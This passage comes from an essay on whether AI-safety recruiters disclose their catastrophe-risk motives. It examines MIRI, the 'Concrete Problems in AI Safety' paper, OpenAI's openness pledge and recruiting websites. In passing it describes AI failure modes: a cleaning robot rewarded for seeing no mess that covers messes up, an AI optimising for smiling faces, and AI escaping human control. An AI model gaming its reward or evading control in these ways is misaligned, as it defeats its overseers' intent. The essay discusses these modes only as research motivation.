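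Muehlhauser replied that he had already written a draft along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the framing because they expected it to lead researchers into work that was "barely valuable at all", but he still thought it worthwhile.

For Steinhardt, the pitch was a fair statement of his own view. He told Muehlhauser that he didn't share all of MIRI's beliefs about self-improving AI and that some of the first claims he had seen on its website struck him as wrong, but he thought the safety of autonomous systems was really important. He also cared about the long term, and he recommended the pitch partly because it could get others to care without first accepting "the controversial things". But he pictured a continuous scale from present systems to those of a few decades later, so software errors were the near-term end of what worried him. A student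 who joined him to prevent those errors would have been working on a problem Steinhardt wanted solved for its own sake.

Muehlhauser also believed the pitch. He said the usual argument for proving safety-critical software correct didn't depend on "planetary stakes". However, he thought a strongly self-improving AI was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because developers couldn't just test it, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. He most wanted researchers to take up that problem, which the pitch doesn't mention. The same pitch therefore gave Steinhardt's view but only part of Muehlhauser's.

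Steinhardt's views later changed. By 2022, when he wrote *More is different for AI*, he thought most machine learning researchers underrated the more philosophical worries. If he had still been using the 2014 pitch, the same words would have left out more of what he believed.

### What happened when researchers didn't know the purpose

What Muehlhauser had seen at MIRI's workshops on its research problems counted against his own draft. It mattered a great deal whether participants asked how an AI would use a result or treated the question as an interesting logic puzzle. People writing for a mathematics journal chose different parts of a problem from people trying to build "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for a very capable AI that is safe for humanity. Those writing for a journal could work all day on something that looked very close to MIRI's concerns and produce nothing of value to MIRI. People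 explicitly thinking about Friendly AI had made by far the most new progress.

He concluded that even if MIRI adopted the software-errors pitch, he would still have "the problem of getting people to care". The pitch might attract researchers, but they wouldn't learn from it which problems to choose.

This is one man's impression, and he gave no numbers. MIRI decided what counted as progress, and the participants who thought about Friendly AI may also have been the keenest and spent the most time on it. But Muehlhauser liked the pitch and had written a version of it, so he had no obvious reason to invent a problem. His observation is the closest thing to direct evidence for the worry that Ben, having heard only about deployed systems, would spend three years on the wrong kind of robustness.

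Steinhardt expected less trouble in some fields than in others. Many researchers could see how program synthesis, in which software writes programs to meet a formal specification, might make AI safer. But few saw the relevance of decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Steinhardt doubted that it was relevant. If he was right, a recruiter does less damage by leaving out her purpose when the listener can infer it from the problem. Ana's subject lies between these two. Ben can see why a model should notice unfamiliar inputs, but he can't guess why Ana thinks some of its failures matter far more than others.

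### Whether Muehlhauser misled anyone

The main evidence against Muehlhauser is that he judged the framing by how well it would work, calling it "more compelling" for most researchers than an argument about self-improving superintelligence. The critics he mentioned worried about wasted effort, and in the published version neither he nor Steinhardt asks whether the framing would be honest.

Muehlhauser had reasoned similarly three months earlier, at a meeting with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell at the time. In the transcript released by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser gives several reasons for the institute's move towards technical research, including that nobody else would do it and that academics took more interest in technical work. He also says that technical problems attracted very clever people more easily than strategy questions did, and that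 he wanted the same people to think about strategy as well.

But he didn't hide the strategic questions from the people he attracted. He told the meeting that he was starting a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of very advanced AI, and getting some workshop participants to join. They met the technical problems first and the larger argument soon afterwards. In January he complained that he kept trying to interest AI researchers in long-term risk and they wouldn't read about it, which also suggests that he wasn't concealing his purpose.

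Muehlhauser also imagined following the software-errors pitch with a list of the research MIRI found most promising, while noting that other researchers preferred other topics. MIRI published both conversations online, where any potential recruit could read them.

Neither conversation records him using the draft on anyone. If he had sent a researcher only the argument about software errors, he would have been doing roughly what Ana does in the silent pitch. He would have been misleading the researcher if, when asked why MIRI preferred its particular problems, he had kept talking about software errors.

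### The 2016 paper on accidents

The approach Steinhardt recommended reached a much larger audience two years later with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman.

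"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because the shortest route goes through it. It might cover up a mess with something it can't see through, because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. While trying out new ways to clean, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Ana studies the fifth problem, which is how a system should behave when its inputs differ from its training data.

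"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains its framing in the introduction. It says that much of the public discussion had been about extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. It cites Bostrom's book for these scenarios, so a curious reader could look up what the paper was setting aside.

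Readers of the paper knew that the authors had chosen not to rely on an argument, and roughly why. Ben wouldn't know from Ana's silent pitch that she had left one out.

Attentive readers could find other clues. Near the end, the authors describe a "Futurist Community" concerned about superintelligence, which includes MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They contrast its work with their own empirical approach, which they expect to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They say that informal writing by two of them inspired parts of the paper, and they cite Christiano's blog, *AI Control*. The acknowledgements thank Karnofsky and disclose that Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In the conclusion, the authors say that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge than that of small ones but that preparing for it is prudent.

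### What people involved with the paper said elsewhere

In his announcement on Google's research blog, Olah described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". This is very different from Ana's minor-reason pitch, in which she says she does the work because systems fail now. Olah told readers that present failures were not the main point, although he didn't say how bad future ones might be.

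On the same day, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to a different audience in a short post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that treated risks from advanced AI as one of its causes, and he disclosed that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable those risks were, and said it showed the sort of research he would be most excited to fund.

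A suspicious reader could see two messages, practical engineering for the researchers and a step towards preventing catastrophe for the donors. But people can advise a funder without sharing all its reasons, and Karnofsky posted this publicly. The paper doesn't mention the advisory roles. Mentioning them would have put off some students and attracted others who hoped for a grant.

The most useful evidence is a late August interview with Amodei, published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. Amodei said he had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a while and found it thought-provoking. He accepted that "we may face these extreme scenarios eventually" and was glad someone was thinking about them. He also said that if a system more powerful than humans had the problems described in the paper, some of Bostrom's scenarios could follow, a connection the paper does not state.

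He then said that his difference with people who worry about the long term was "more tactical". In context, he was talking about how to do research. He wanted to test whether a system had a problem, see which part of it showed up, and try again, because science had made a lot of progress this way. Taken alone, the word "tactical" suggests that he shared their goal and only disagreed about how to sell it.

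The 2013 meeting supports the innocent interpretation. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is supposed to make people happy but optimises for smiling faces and covers the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this sort of failure implausible. They also thought that academics only needed a problem described in plain English, since they are trained to formalise problems themselves. Yudkowsky expected MIRI to have to solve at least half of each problem before handing it over. The paper, with its office robot, looks much like what Amodei and Steinhardt had argued for three years earlier. They seem to have preferred the engineering approach both because they believed in it and because it appealed to their colleagues.

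Amodei's account of how he became interested in safety is less complete. He traced it to speech recognition systems that failed on unfamiliar accents, and said his concern was reinforced when Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, about a year before the interview. Yet in October 2013, while still a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, he had argued at length with Yudkowsky about how to make very powerful AI safe. Karnofsky mentioned in that conversation that he and Amodei had often discussed MIRI's strategy. People seldom give a full history of their interests when an interviewer asks, and Amodei brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky himself a few minutes later. But someone who heard only his first answer would have got the most conventional version of the story.

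### What a reader of the paper alone would have believed

If Ben had read the paper in 2016 and nothing else about it, he would have learned that the authors expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial, that they thought accidents would matter more as systems became more autonomous, and that some people worried about superintelligence. All of this was true. He would probably also have concluded that the authors did not share that worry, since they describe the "Futurist Community" from the outside and introduce their own work with the words "By contrast".

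That conclusion would have been roughly right about some of them but wrong about Christiano, who took the practical route because he was worried about superintelligence. It would have been too simple for Amodei, who was sceptical of particular scenarios but thought the general danger might become real.

The authors are unlikely to have intended this impression. A group trying to hide its connections to people who feared superintelligence would not have cited their book, linked to Christiano's blog and named his grant. Six people with different views also can't easily state a single motive in a joint paper, and readers of technical papers don't expect one. The words "By contrast" introduce a real difference in what the two groups studied.

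On the other side, the authors benefited from the impression. Amodei was pleased that journalists had seen them as serious engineers, not alarmists about "Terminator robots". Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said they were "the right people asking the right questions". He might have been less enthusiastic if the introduction had said that some of the authors thought superintelligence could be a serious danger. Amodei's own explanation was that critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and the paper gave them something they could work on. Both explanations could be true, and the interview doesn't show how much each contributed.

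The paper also helped to recruit people, whether or not its authors saw it that way. Amodei told Conn's listeners that too few researchers had been working on these problems a year earlier, and that a number of people had come to him wanting to work on them since he joined OpenAI. Anyone who asked him why he cared would presumably have heard something like what he said in the interview, but a student who just picked a problem from the paper to work on would not have.

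On balance, the authors withheld part of what motivated some of them but did not mislead readers. They could have prevented the most likely misunderstanding by adding one sentence, such as "Some of us also take these scenarios seriously, and we hope this work will help with them." Amodei said about as much in public ten weeks later, so he probably was not determined to keep it secret.

Amodei's current estimate of the risk shouldn't count against the paper. He gave it about ten years later, after AI had advanced enormously, and in 2013 he was on record as one of Yudkowsky's critics.

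### OpenAI's promise of openness

When OpenAI's founders announced the company on 11 December 2015, they said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" (OpenAI, 2015). They did not say how this worry might later change the way their researchers worked.

The announcement promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". OpenAI would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. The founders presented this openness as part of being a nonprofit, which could build value for everyone instead of for shareholders. They gave no date or condition on which it might end.

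The post was a recruiting pitch. Three days before it appeared, Musk had written to his co-chair, Sam Altman, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Joining could mean a large pay cut. In February 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, and one candidate he wanted was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. We don't know how far openness swayed anyone, but a nonprofit that paid so much less had to offer researchers something Facebook didn't.

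Three weeks after the announcement, someone wrote to Musk that making AI open source could be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016. He wrote that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI.

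Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes the bracketed words and concludes that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic".

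That goes further than the email does. Sutskever was one of several founders, and he was answering somebody who thought OpenAI was too open, so he had little reason to list the benefits of openness. Musk gave another motive in April 2016, when he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep power over AI widely distributed. Still, recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything, and he already expected that policy to end.

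### When the founders planned to be less open

Sutskever wrote his email after the announcement, so it can't prove what he was thinking when the company made its promise. An email from Altman dated 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) released in a post about its dispute with Musk, is better evidence on this point. Altman planned to include in the bylaws a requirement that the board consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". So at least one founder was already planning an exception to openness three weeks before the announcement, which didn't mention the exception.

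The same email contains the best evidence in the founders' favour. Altman wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule. If they did, recruits could have learned before signing that OpenAI might hold back dangerous work, and the rule's absence from a blog post would matter much less. But the email shows only the plan, and Musk's reply was about the company's structure.

Within a few months, the founders were prepared to talk about the exception. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *WIRED* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In an early mission statement, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some information private in the long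 term. The statement probably dates from 2017, because OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers when it was written, and Sutskever put the headcount at 55 that July.

These later statements make it hard to argue that the founders had to keep the plan secret. If they had said in 2015 that they would publish nearly everything at first and hold back dangerous results later, they would probably have lost few recruits, and people who cared deeply about open research could have reconsidered joining. Publishing Sutskever's reason would have been more awkward, because researchers who read that the company was sharing everything partly to hire them would have wondered what it would do once it had enough staff.

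### OpenAI's reading of the email and the 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by releasing some of the old emails, and argued in a post on 5 March that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (OpenAI, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things a person can. The company cited Sutskever's explanation and Musk's "Yup" as proof.

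This is convincing as an argument about Musk. But the main text of the post cuts off the quotation from Sutskever just before the words about recruitment. OpenAI had released the whole email, which let other people quote those words, so it didn't suppress them. But the version most people would read left out the words that mattered most to the researchers OpenAI had hired.

The founders may have agreed among themselves on OpenAI's interpretation, that "open" meant sharing the benefits, but researchers who read in December 2015 that they would be encouraged to publish their papers and code had no way to know this. They would naturally have expected the promise to last.

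The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, confronted Musk with the "yup" email and asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The exchange made it harder for Musk to present himself as a victim of OpenAI's turn away from openness. But it was irrelevant to whether OpenAI had misled its recruits, who hadn't seen the email.

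The court didn't examine Sutskever's safety argument for secrecy either. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, saying this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*, 2026). He was right, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the founders deceived anyone. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned a donor who gave $38 million and helped write the announcement, which would be weak evidence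 about whether researchers who read it were deceived.

### How the cases rank

The table lists the pitches from least to most misleading. Steinhardt and Muehlhauser have separate rows because the same words left out much more of Muehlhauser's view than of Steinhardt's.

| Pitch | Did the speakers hold the reason they gave? | How could a recruit find out the rest? | What might he lose by not knowing? |
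|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt on software errors | Yes, and it covered most of his concern | By asking him | Very little |
| Amodei and colleagues' paper | Yes, though some had a larger worry as well | From the references, or by asking | Some time on less important versions of the problems |
| Muehlhauser's draft, if used alone | Yes, but it covered only part of his concern | From MIRI's website, or by asking | Months on work that MIRI thought had no value |
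| OpenAI's announcement | Probably, but at least one founder had another reason | From his contract, if Altman carried out his plan, or from later statements | Freedom to publish, after taking lower pay |

The order of the middle two is debatable. Muehlhauser talked about long-term risk more openly than the paper does, and he might rank above some of its authors if we were judging people instead of pitches. His draft ranks lower because he had already seen researchers go wrong when they didn't know the purpose of the work.

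OpenAI ranks last because readers would have taken its policy of encouraging publication as permanent, Altman was already planning an exception, and people were using the announcement to decide where to work. The announcement contains no clear falsehood, since the founders did encourage publication and nobody could have known in 2015 how long that would last. If the employment contracts stated the exception, OpenAI should rank higher, perhaps above Muehlhauser's draft.

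A pitch's rank depends on whether the recruit would have chosen differently if he had known what the recruiter knew, and whether he had a realistic way to find out before he committed himself. How much the pitch says about catastrophe matters much less. Steinhardt's doesn't mention the subject and ranks first, while OpenAI's warned of enormous damage to society and ranks last.

By that standard, Ana's silent pitch ranks close to Muehlhauser's draft. It may be slightly worse if Ben can't find anything she has written about her fears. Her minor-reason pitch is worse than all four, because she claims to be moved by a reason that doesn't move her at all. Nothing in these documents shows Steinhardt, Muehlhauser, the paper's authors or OpenAI's founders doing that.

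## Disclosing the motive: what to say, when and to whom

Ana can open with a technical problem and still be honest with Ben, but she needs to decide beforehand what she will tell him and by when. If she decides during the conversation, she will probably skip whatever seems likely to put him off. She can prepare in five steps.

1. Write down, for nobody's eyes but her own, the reason without which she would stop doing the work. For Ana, that is her fear of a catastrophe.
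2. List the decisions Ben may take because of the pitch. He might read a paper, join a group, accept money or give up his thesis topic.
3. Match what she tells him to what he stakes. The more a decision costs him, the more he should hear first, while he can still easily say no.
4. Add a signpost to any version that leaves the reason out, so that he knows there is something to ask about.
5. Prepare a true answer to "Is this about AI killing everyone?" and practise saying it aloud.

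Writing the reason down helps because a recruiter who has repeatedly talked about hospitals may half believe that they are why she does the work. If Ana has applied for a grant, she can also compare her written reason with the application, since people usually tell funders why they think a project matters. If she gave the funder and Ben different reasons, she needs to correct one of the two accounts.

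Practising the answer helps prevent a reflexive denial. Ana would never plan to deny her motive, but if Ben asked his question in front of a sceptical professor, she might laugh and say "No, nothing like that" before thinking.

### What Ana tells Ben at each stage

At a conference, Ben risks wasting five minutes, and perhaps an evening reading one of her papers. Ana can give the silent pitch and add, "I picked this problem because I have bigger worries about where AI is going, but the experiments don't depend on them." If he asks what the worries are, she can say, "I think there's about a one in five chance that it ends in catastrophe. Plenty of good people think that's far too high. Do you want the argument, or shall we stick to the experiments?"

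Messinger and Critch warn that it takes work to phrase a signpost without causing needless alarm, so Ana should settle on her wording before the conference.

Hardly anything Ben is told at this stage comes too late, since he hasn't given anything up. But if the chat goes well and Ana likes him enough to invite him to spend the summer in her group, he needs the full pitch before he answers.

Joining a reading group is a bigger commitment for Ben than it seems. He gives up ten evenings, and the reading list shapes his idea of which problems matter. He also makes friends there, which will make it harder to refuse whatever Ana suggests next. So the invitation should explain why the group exists: "We read technical papers on robustness. I started the group because I think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and some of the regulars think I'm wrong. In week two we read that argument and the best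 replies to it." Telling him in week seven would be too late, because by then the papers might have turned to loss of control, and Ben would have worked out for himself what the first six weeks were leading up to.

Suppose Ana then offers Ben a six-month funded project. Before he accepts, she should give him the full pitch and tell him about the money: "The fund paying for this mostly makes grants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and that's how I argued for the project. Here's my application. If the method helps hospitals but doesn't reduce that risk, I'll write it up and move on, but you might want to stay with it." The application lets Ben check whether she told the funder the same thing. Telling him after he had turned down another placement would be too late, even if he hadn't signed anything.

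When Ben considers changing his thesis topic, he stakes several years, the work he has already done and his relationship with his present supervisor. Ana's motive is no longer enough. He also needs to know when she expects human-level AI, what would make her abandon robustness, and what she doubts about her own research, because any of these could leave him stranded. She might say:

"I could decide in two years that something else matters more. If I do, I'll still supervise this thesis to the end. Before you answer, please talk to the student who left my group last year, and to somebody who thinks I'm wrong about the risk. There's no deadline."

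She should not promise to supervise him unless she can keep the promise. The best time to say all this is when she first suggests the change, before he gets attached to the idea. It is too late once he has told his supervisor he is leaving.

If Ana misses one of these moments, she should still tell him and offer to repair what she can: "I should have told you this in March. If you'd like to go back to your old topic, I'll help you." Telling him late is much better than saying nothing, though she can't claim his original choice was informed.

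### What employers learned from describing the drawbacks

Employers have tried something similar for decades with realistic job previews, which tell applicants about a job's drawbacks as well as its attractions. *Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015) describes a 1956 study in which some insurance agents received a realistic booklet before accepting the job and others received the usual recruiting booklet. Over the first six months, turnover was 30% lower among the agents who received the realistic booklet.

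Later research found much smaller effects. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) combined 40 studies. Solove reports that the corrected correlation between getting a preview and leaving the job was −0.05 for all departures and −0.06 for voluntary ones. Earnest, Allen and Landis did a similar analysis in 2011 and found −0.04 and −0.07 respectively. If half of all recruits saw a preview and half of all recruits left, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of those who saw a preview left, compared with 53% of those who didn't.

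Previews had more effect on what people expected. Applicants who saw one started with lower expectations, with a correlation of −0.18 in Phillips's analysis and −0.12 in the later one. Phillips found almost no effect on job satisfaction (−0.01) and a slight improvement in performance (0.05).

John Wanous, who coined the term "realistic job preview", proposed four reasons why the method might work: people who would dislike the job turn it down, those who accept are less disappointed, they prepare for the difficult parts, and they think better of an employer who was honest with them. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a summary of the research for American child welfare agencies, reports that Earnest and colleagues' analysis favoured the last reason. Previews made employers seem more honest, which new staff took as a sign that the employer cared about them. But a 1985 meta-analysis had found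 that previews made employers seem less honest and supportive. That finding rested on only four studies, and Solove suggests that the applicants may have found the frankness harsh.

This is only mildly encouraging for Ana. The previews described working conditions, not the employer's deeper purpose, and Solove's own study of call-centre staff found no significant effect on turnover. If Ana discloses her motive to make her students more loyal, she will probably be disappointed. The effect on expectations is a better reason to disclose, since the point of telling Ben is to let him decide with accurate information. Solove also cites a 1997 argument that employers owe applicants realistic information even if the evidence for its benefits is weak.

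It is less clear whether candour drives people away. QIC-WD reports that job previews make an employer less attractive, and Earnest and colleagues found that more applicants ruled themselves out when given one. But Phillips found that people given previews were less likely to drop out during recruitment.

If a recruiter waits until someone has joined to mention the drawbacks, the recruit learns about them too late to consider them when deciding. Ben, for example, would hear about the 20% during the first week of his new thesis. The findings on timing could still tempt a recruiter to wait. Phillips found that previews reduced turnover more when employers gave them just before hiring, but the 2011 analysis found slightly better results when they gave them afterwards. QIC-WD suggests the later timing to employers who are short of applicants, because the bad news then can't discourage anyone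 from applying.

Some of the practical advice suits Ana better. Previews given face to face reduced overall turnover more than written or filmed ones. Wanous wanted people who already did the job to give the previews, because applicants suspect recruiters of ulterior motives. Ana's students should therefore talk to Ben without her in the room. Other researchers recommended focusing on specific, important facts that an applicant couldn't easily discover elsewhere. For Ben, one such fact is that Ana would drop robustness research if she stopped fearing a catastrophe.

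### What recruiting organisations say about themselves

An organisation has to state its motive on its website because it can't wait for visitors to ask. Three organisations that recruit for AI safety do this, some more frankly than others.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, is the most explicit about its motive. On its strategy page, it says that it focuses on "existential-scale issues stemming from the creation of advanced AI" and that humanity could go extinct. It lists its moral assumptions, including the importance of future generations, and says it would change its activities if it stopped thinking AI was the most pressing problem. Ben needs the same kind of admission from Ana. Elsewhere on its site, 80,000 Hours names its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

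80,000 Hours has been less consistent about when it expects very capable AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) calls it plausible that companies will develop AGI "within the next decade". In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers mostly know the arguments already, 80,000 Hours says "by 2030". Both can be true, and the difference may just be an edit to one version. On its strategy page, the charity gives a third date, saying that AI able to do most economically valuable mental work is likely by 2040 and could come much sooner. In a footnote, it explains that it chose a conservative date to keep the page from becoming outdated, and asks readers not to treat 2040 as its current view. The footnote helps, but a student planning a doctorate would want that explanation in the main text.

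BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses, describes the stakes in broader terms. Its *About us* page gives its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". The page for *AGI Strategy*, the course most people take first, contrasts "extraordinary flourishing" with "catastrophic harm", so applicants learn roughly what worries the organisers before they apply.

BlueDot Impact's summary of its technical course, which is aimed partly at machine learning researchers, mentions safety techniques, research gaps and where to contribute. Someone who read only the summary would get something close to a pitch that leaves out the motive. The course title, "Technical AI Safety", hints at the motive, and the organisation's mission appears a little earlier in the same document. Adding a clause about why the course exists would remove most of the doubt about the motive.

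MATS, the mentoring programme for early-career researchers, starts with the benefits to a researcher. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* tells fellows that they can devote their energy to "the world's most important problem". It identifies that problem as "reducing risks from unaligned artificial intelligence" only near the bottom, in a paragraph inviting people to join the staff. MATS's About page refers only to the "technical and strategic challenges posed by increasingly capable AI systems".

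Few applicants are likely to be misled, because the page's title includes alignment and one former fellow's profile mentions "extinction risks". But when MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, it named the risk near the start. As 80,000 Hours did with its date, MATS gave its plainest wording to the readers who needed it least. This may be more habit than strategy, since people speak more freely to an audience they know.

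MATS also published a longer post in January 2026 for people who wanted to know what the programme is like before applying. A recruiter could easily publish a similar post that also explains how the organisation's fears affect which projects it accepts.

### Wording for a web page, a job advertisement and a funder

A statement of motive should appear on the page where people apply. Someone who follows a link to a course may never open the About page. An organisation that wants to keep an engineering framing could use wording like this:

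- Web page: "We teach engineers to make machine learning systems behave as intended. We started because we think advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. You don't have to agree to take the course."
- Job advertisement: "You would build tests that show when a model is facing unfamiliar inputs. We chose this work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and if we found a better way to do that, we would ask you to switch."
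- Funder: "Most of our money comes from the fund named below, which supports us as part of its work on catastrophic risk from AI."

Course applicants should see the disclosure before they enroll, and job applicants before they resign from their current job, so a welcome email is too late.

Organisations are sometimes franker in job advertisements than on course pages. In 2025 BlueDot Impact invited applications from people who wanted to ensure that AI "benefits rather than destroys humanity". That sentence would also help a student choosing a course, though a student has less at stake than an employee.

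Naming the funder matters because the funder's priorities may determine what happens to a project. In another 2025 advertisement, BlueDot Impact told applicants that it had raised $35 million from Open Philanthropy. BlueDot's About page now gives a total of $71 million without naming a donor beside the figure, so students who want to know who paid for their free course have to look elsewhere.

If he found the grants, he would also learn why the funder made them. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a three-year grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support* (2024) lists an earlier grant under the same heading. Its description says only that the courses help people "increase the impact of their careers", so anyone who missed the heading might have taken BlueDot for a general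 careers charity.

A funder can avoid this by stating its motive directly. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* tells applicants that most of its grants aim to reduce global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that it welcomes some other kinds of proposal. A project it funds could put almost the same words on its own site.

### The "bait and switch" complaint

Critics accuse effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, of hiding its real purpose from newcomers, many of whom first meet it through charity for the world's poorest. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argued in 2024 that the movement had cared about existential risk from AI from the start. It said the movement's leaders realised that outsiders might find this confusing, so they used causes such as global poverty to attract donations and members, and that they planned this "in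 plain sight" in old forum discussions.

People inside the movement have complained about its introductory course for students. One of them found that three of the five sections on particular causes in the eight-week curriculum concerned longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things we can do. The same person found no criticism of longtermism, even in a week on what the movement might be missing.

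One-sidedness and concealment are different faults. A syllabus with three sections on the long-term future may be one-sided, but it doesn't hide the subject from anyone who reads it before enrolling. A student could still fairly feel tricked if the poster had mentioned only malaria. To judge a particular course, we would need to know what the organisers advertised, whether students saw the topics for the later weeks in advance, and what the organisers said when someone asked why they ran it.

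The movement's defenders point to how it spends its money. *EA is more than longtermism* breaks down by cause the grants made since 2012 by Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 60% of the movement's funds in 2021. Much of the grant money went to global health and development. This is a good answer to the claim that charity was only bait, because hardly anyone would spend so much just to draw people in.

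But it doesn't clear every recruiter, because a movement can sincerely support two causes while one of its student organisers cares about only one of them. If she worries only about AI and tells first-year students that she runs the course because of malaria, she is giving the minor-reason pitch, even if other people in the movement have paid for many mosquito nets.

Some members would rather begin with the risk. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* argues that introductory material relies too much on controversial moral philosophy, which is unnecessary and makes the material less effective. Its argument is about persuasion, but beginning with the risk would also be more honest, since newcomers would know from the first meeting where the course was going.

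80,000 Hours faced a version of the complaint when it announced its shift to AI in 2025. In *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer wrote that the change was potentially justified but that "the lack of transparency and input" was worrying. The charity had announced the change publicly, and it says AI has been its top-ranked problem since 2016. The complaint about input is harder to answer, because announcing a decision doesn't give people a say in it.

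The charity also kept its older material online, which is useful to readers with other interests. But someone who arrives through an old article on global health could easily assume that the charity still puts as much effort into that area as it once did. One forum member asked whether a separate brand for AI careers would avoid the confusion. It might, if each brand named the other. Otherwise, a general careers site that quietly passed its best readers to an AI site would be much closer to what Techdirt describes. It would be simpler to add a line at the top of each older article saying what the charity now concentrates on.

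### When the motive is hard to state

Ana's motive is unusually simple. Many recruiters fear a catastrophe, enjoy the mathematics, need a publication and like their colleagues, and couldn't say how much each of these motivates them. Such a recruiter can look at her past choices. If she has twice turned down better-paid work on ordinary reliability because it had nothing to do with advanced AI, fear of a catastrophe probably motivates her more than she thinks.

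If she still can't tell, she can say so: "I worry about catastrophe, and I also just like this problem. I think I'd carry on if the worry went away, but I'm not certain." Ben then knows what he needs to about whether she might leave. This would be dishonest only if she told students she was uncertain but told her closest colleagues that fear was obviously her main motive. If her motives change while Ben is still working with her, she should tell him.

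A group statement is harder to write when colleagues have different motives. Ana can't tell Ben about a colleague's private fears without permission, and she shouldn't say the group has a single purpose if half its members reject it. She could write: "Some of us do this work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Others want more reliable medical software and think such a catastrophe is unlikely. You can ask whoever would supervise you about their reasons."

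That wording would mislead if the group's director chose every project because of catastrophic risk. Ben most needs to know the motives of the people who control his work, and listing the director's view as one among many would hide how much it matters. EA Funds' phrase "most of our grants" is a useful model, because readers can tell from it roughly how much of the work serves each purpose.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. If an established researcher tells a second-year student that everyone may die and that he could help prevent it, the student may feel ashamed to refuse. Full honesty could then leave him less free than a vague pitch would. 80,000 Hours says that younger people tend to be more willing to change careers and "do unusual things", and gives this as a reason to reach them early. That willingness is also a reason to be careful when recruiting them.

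One-sided evidence adds to the pressure. BlueDot's page for its AGI Strategy course quotes four prominent people on how powerful or dangerous AI could become, and nobody who doubts it. The quotations make the organisers' concern clear, but a reader deciding whether to change career would also benefit from a sceptic's view.

Ana can reduce the pressure on Ben by presenting her motive as the reason for her own choices and waiting until another day to ask for his decision. She can truthfully tell him that one student more or less will hardly change the outcome. She can also let him refuse by email and tell him that, if he does, he will still be welcome at the reading group and she will still write him a reference.

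Ana also has to mean it when she tells Ben he needn't agree with her. If every student she has promoted shares her fear, Ben will notice, and he may start pretending to share it. Before she says this again, she should check whether anyone who disagreed with her has done well in her group.

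## Estimating what discovery costs in trust

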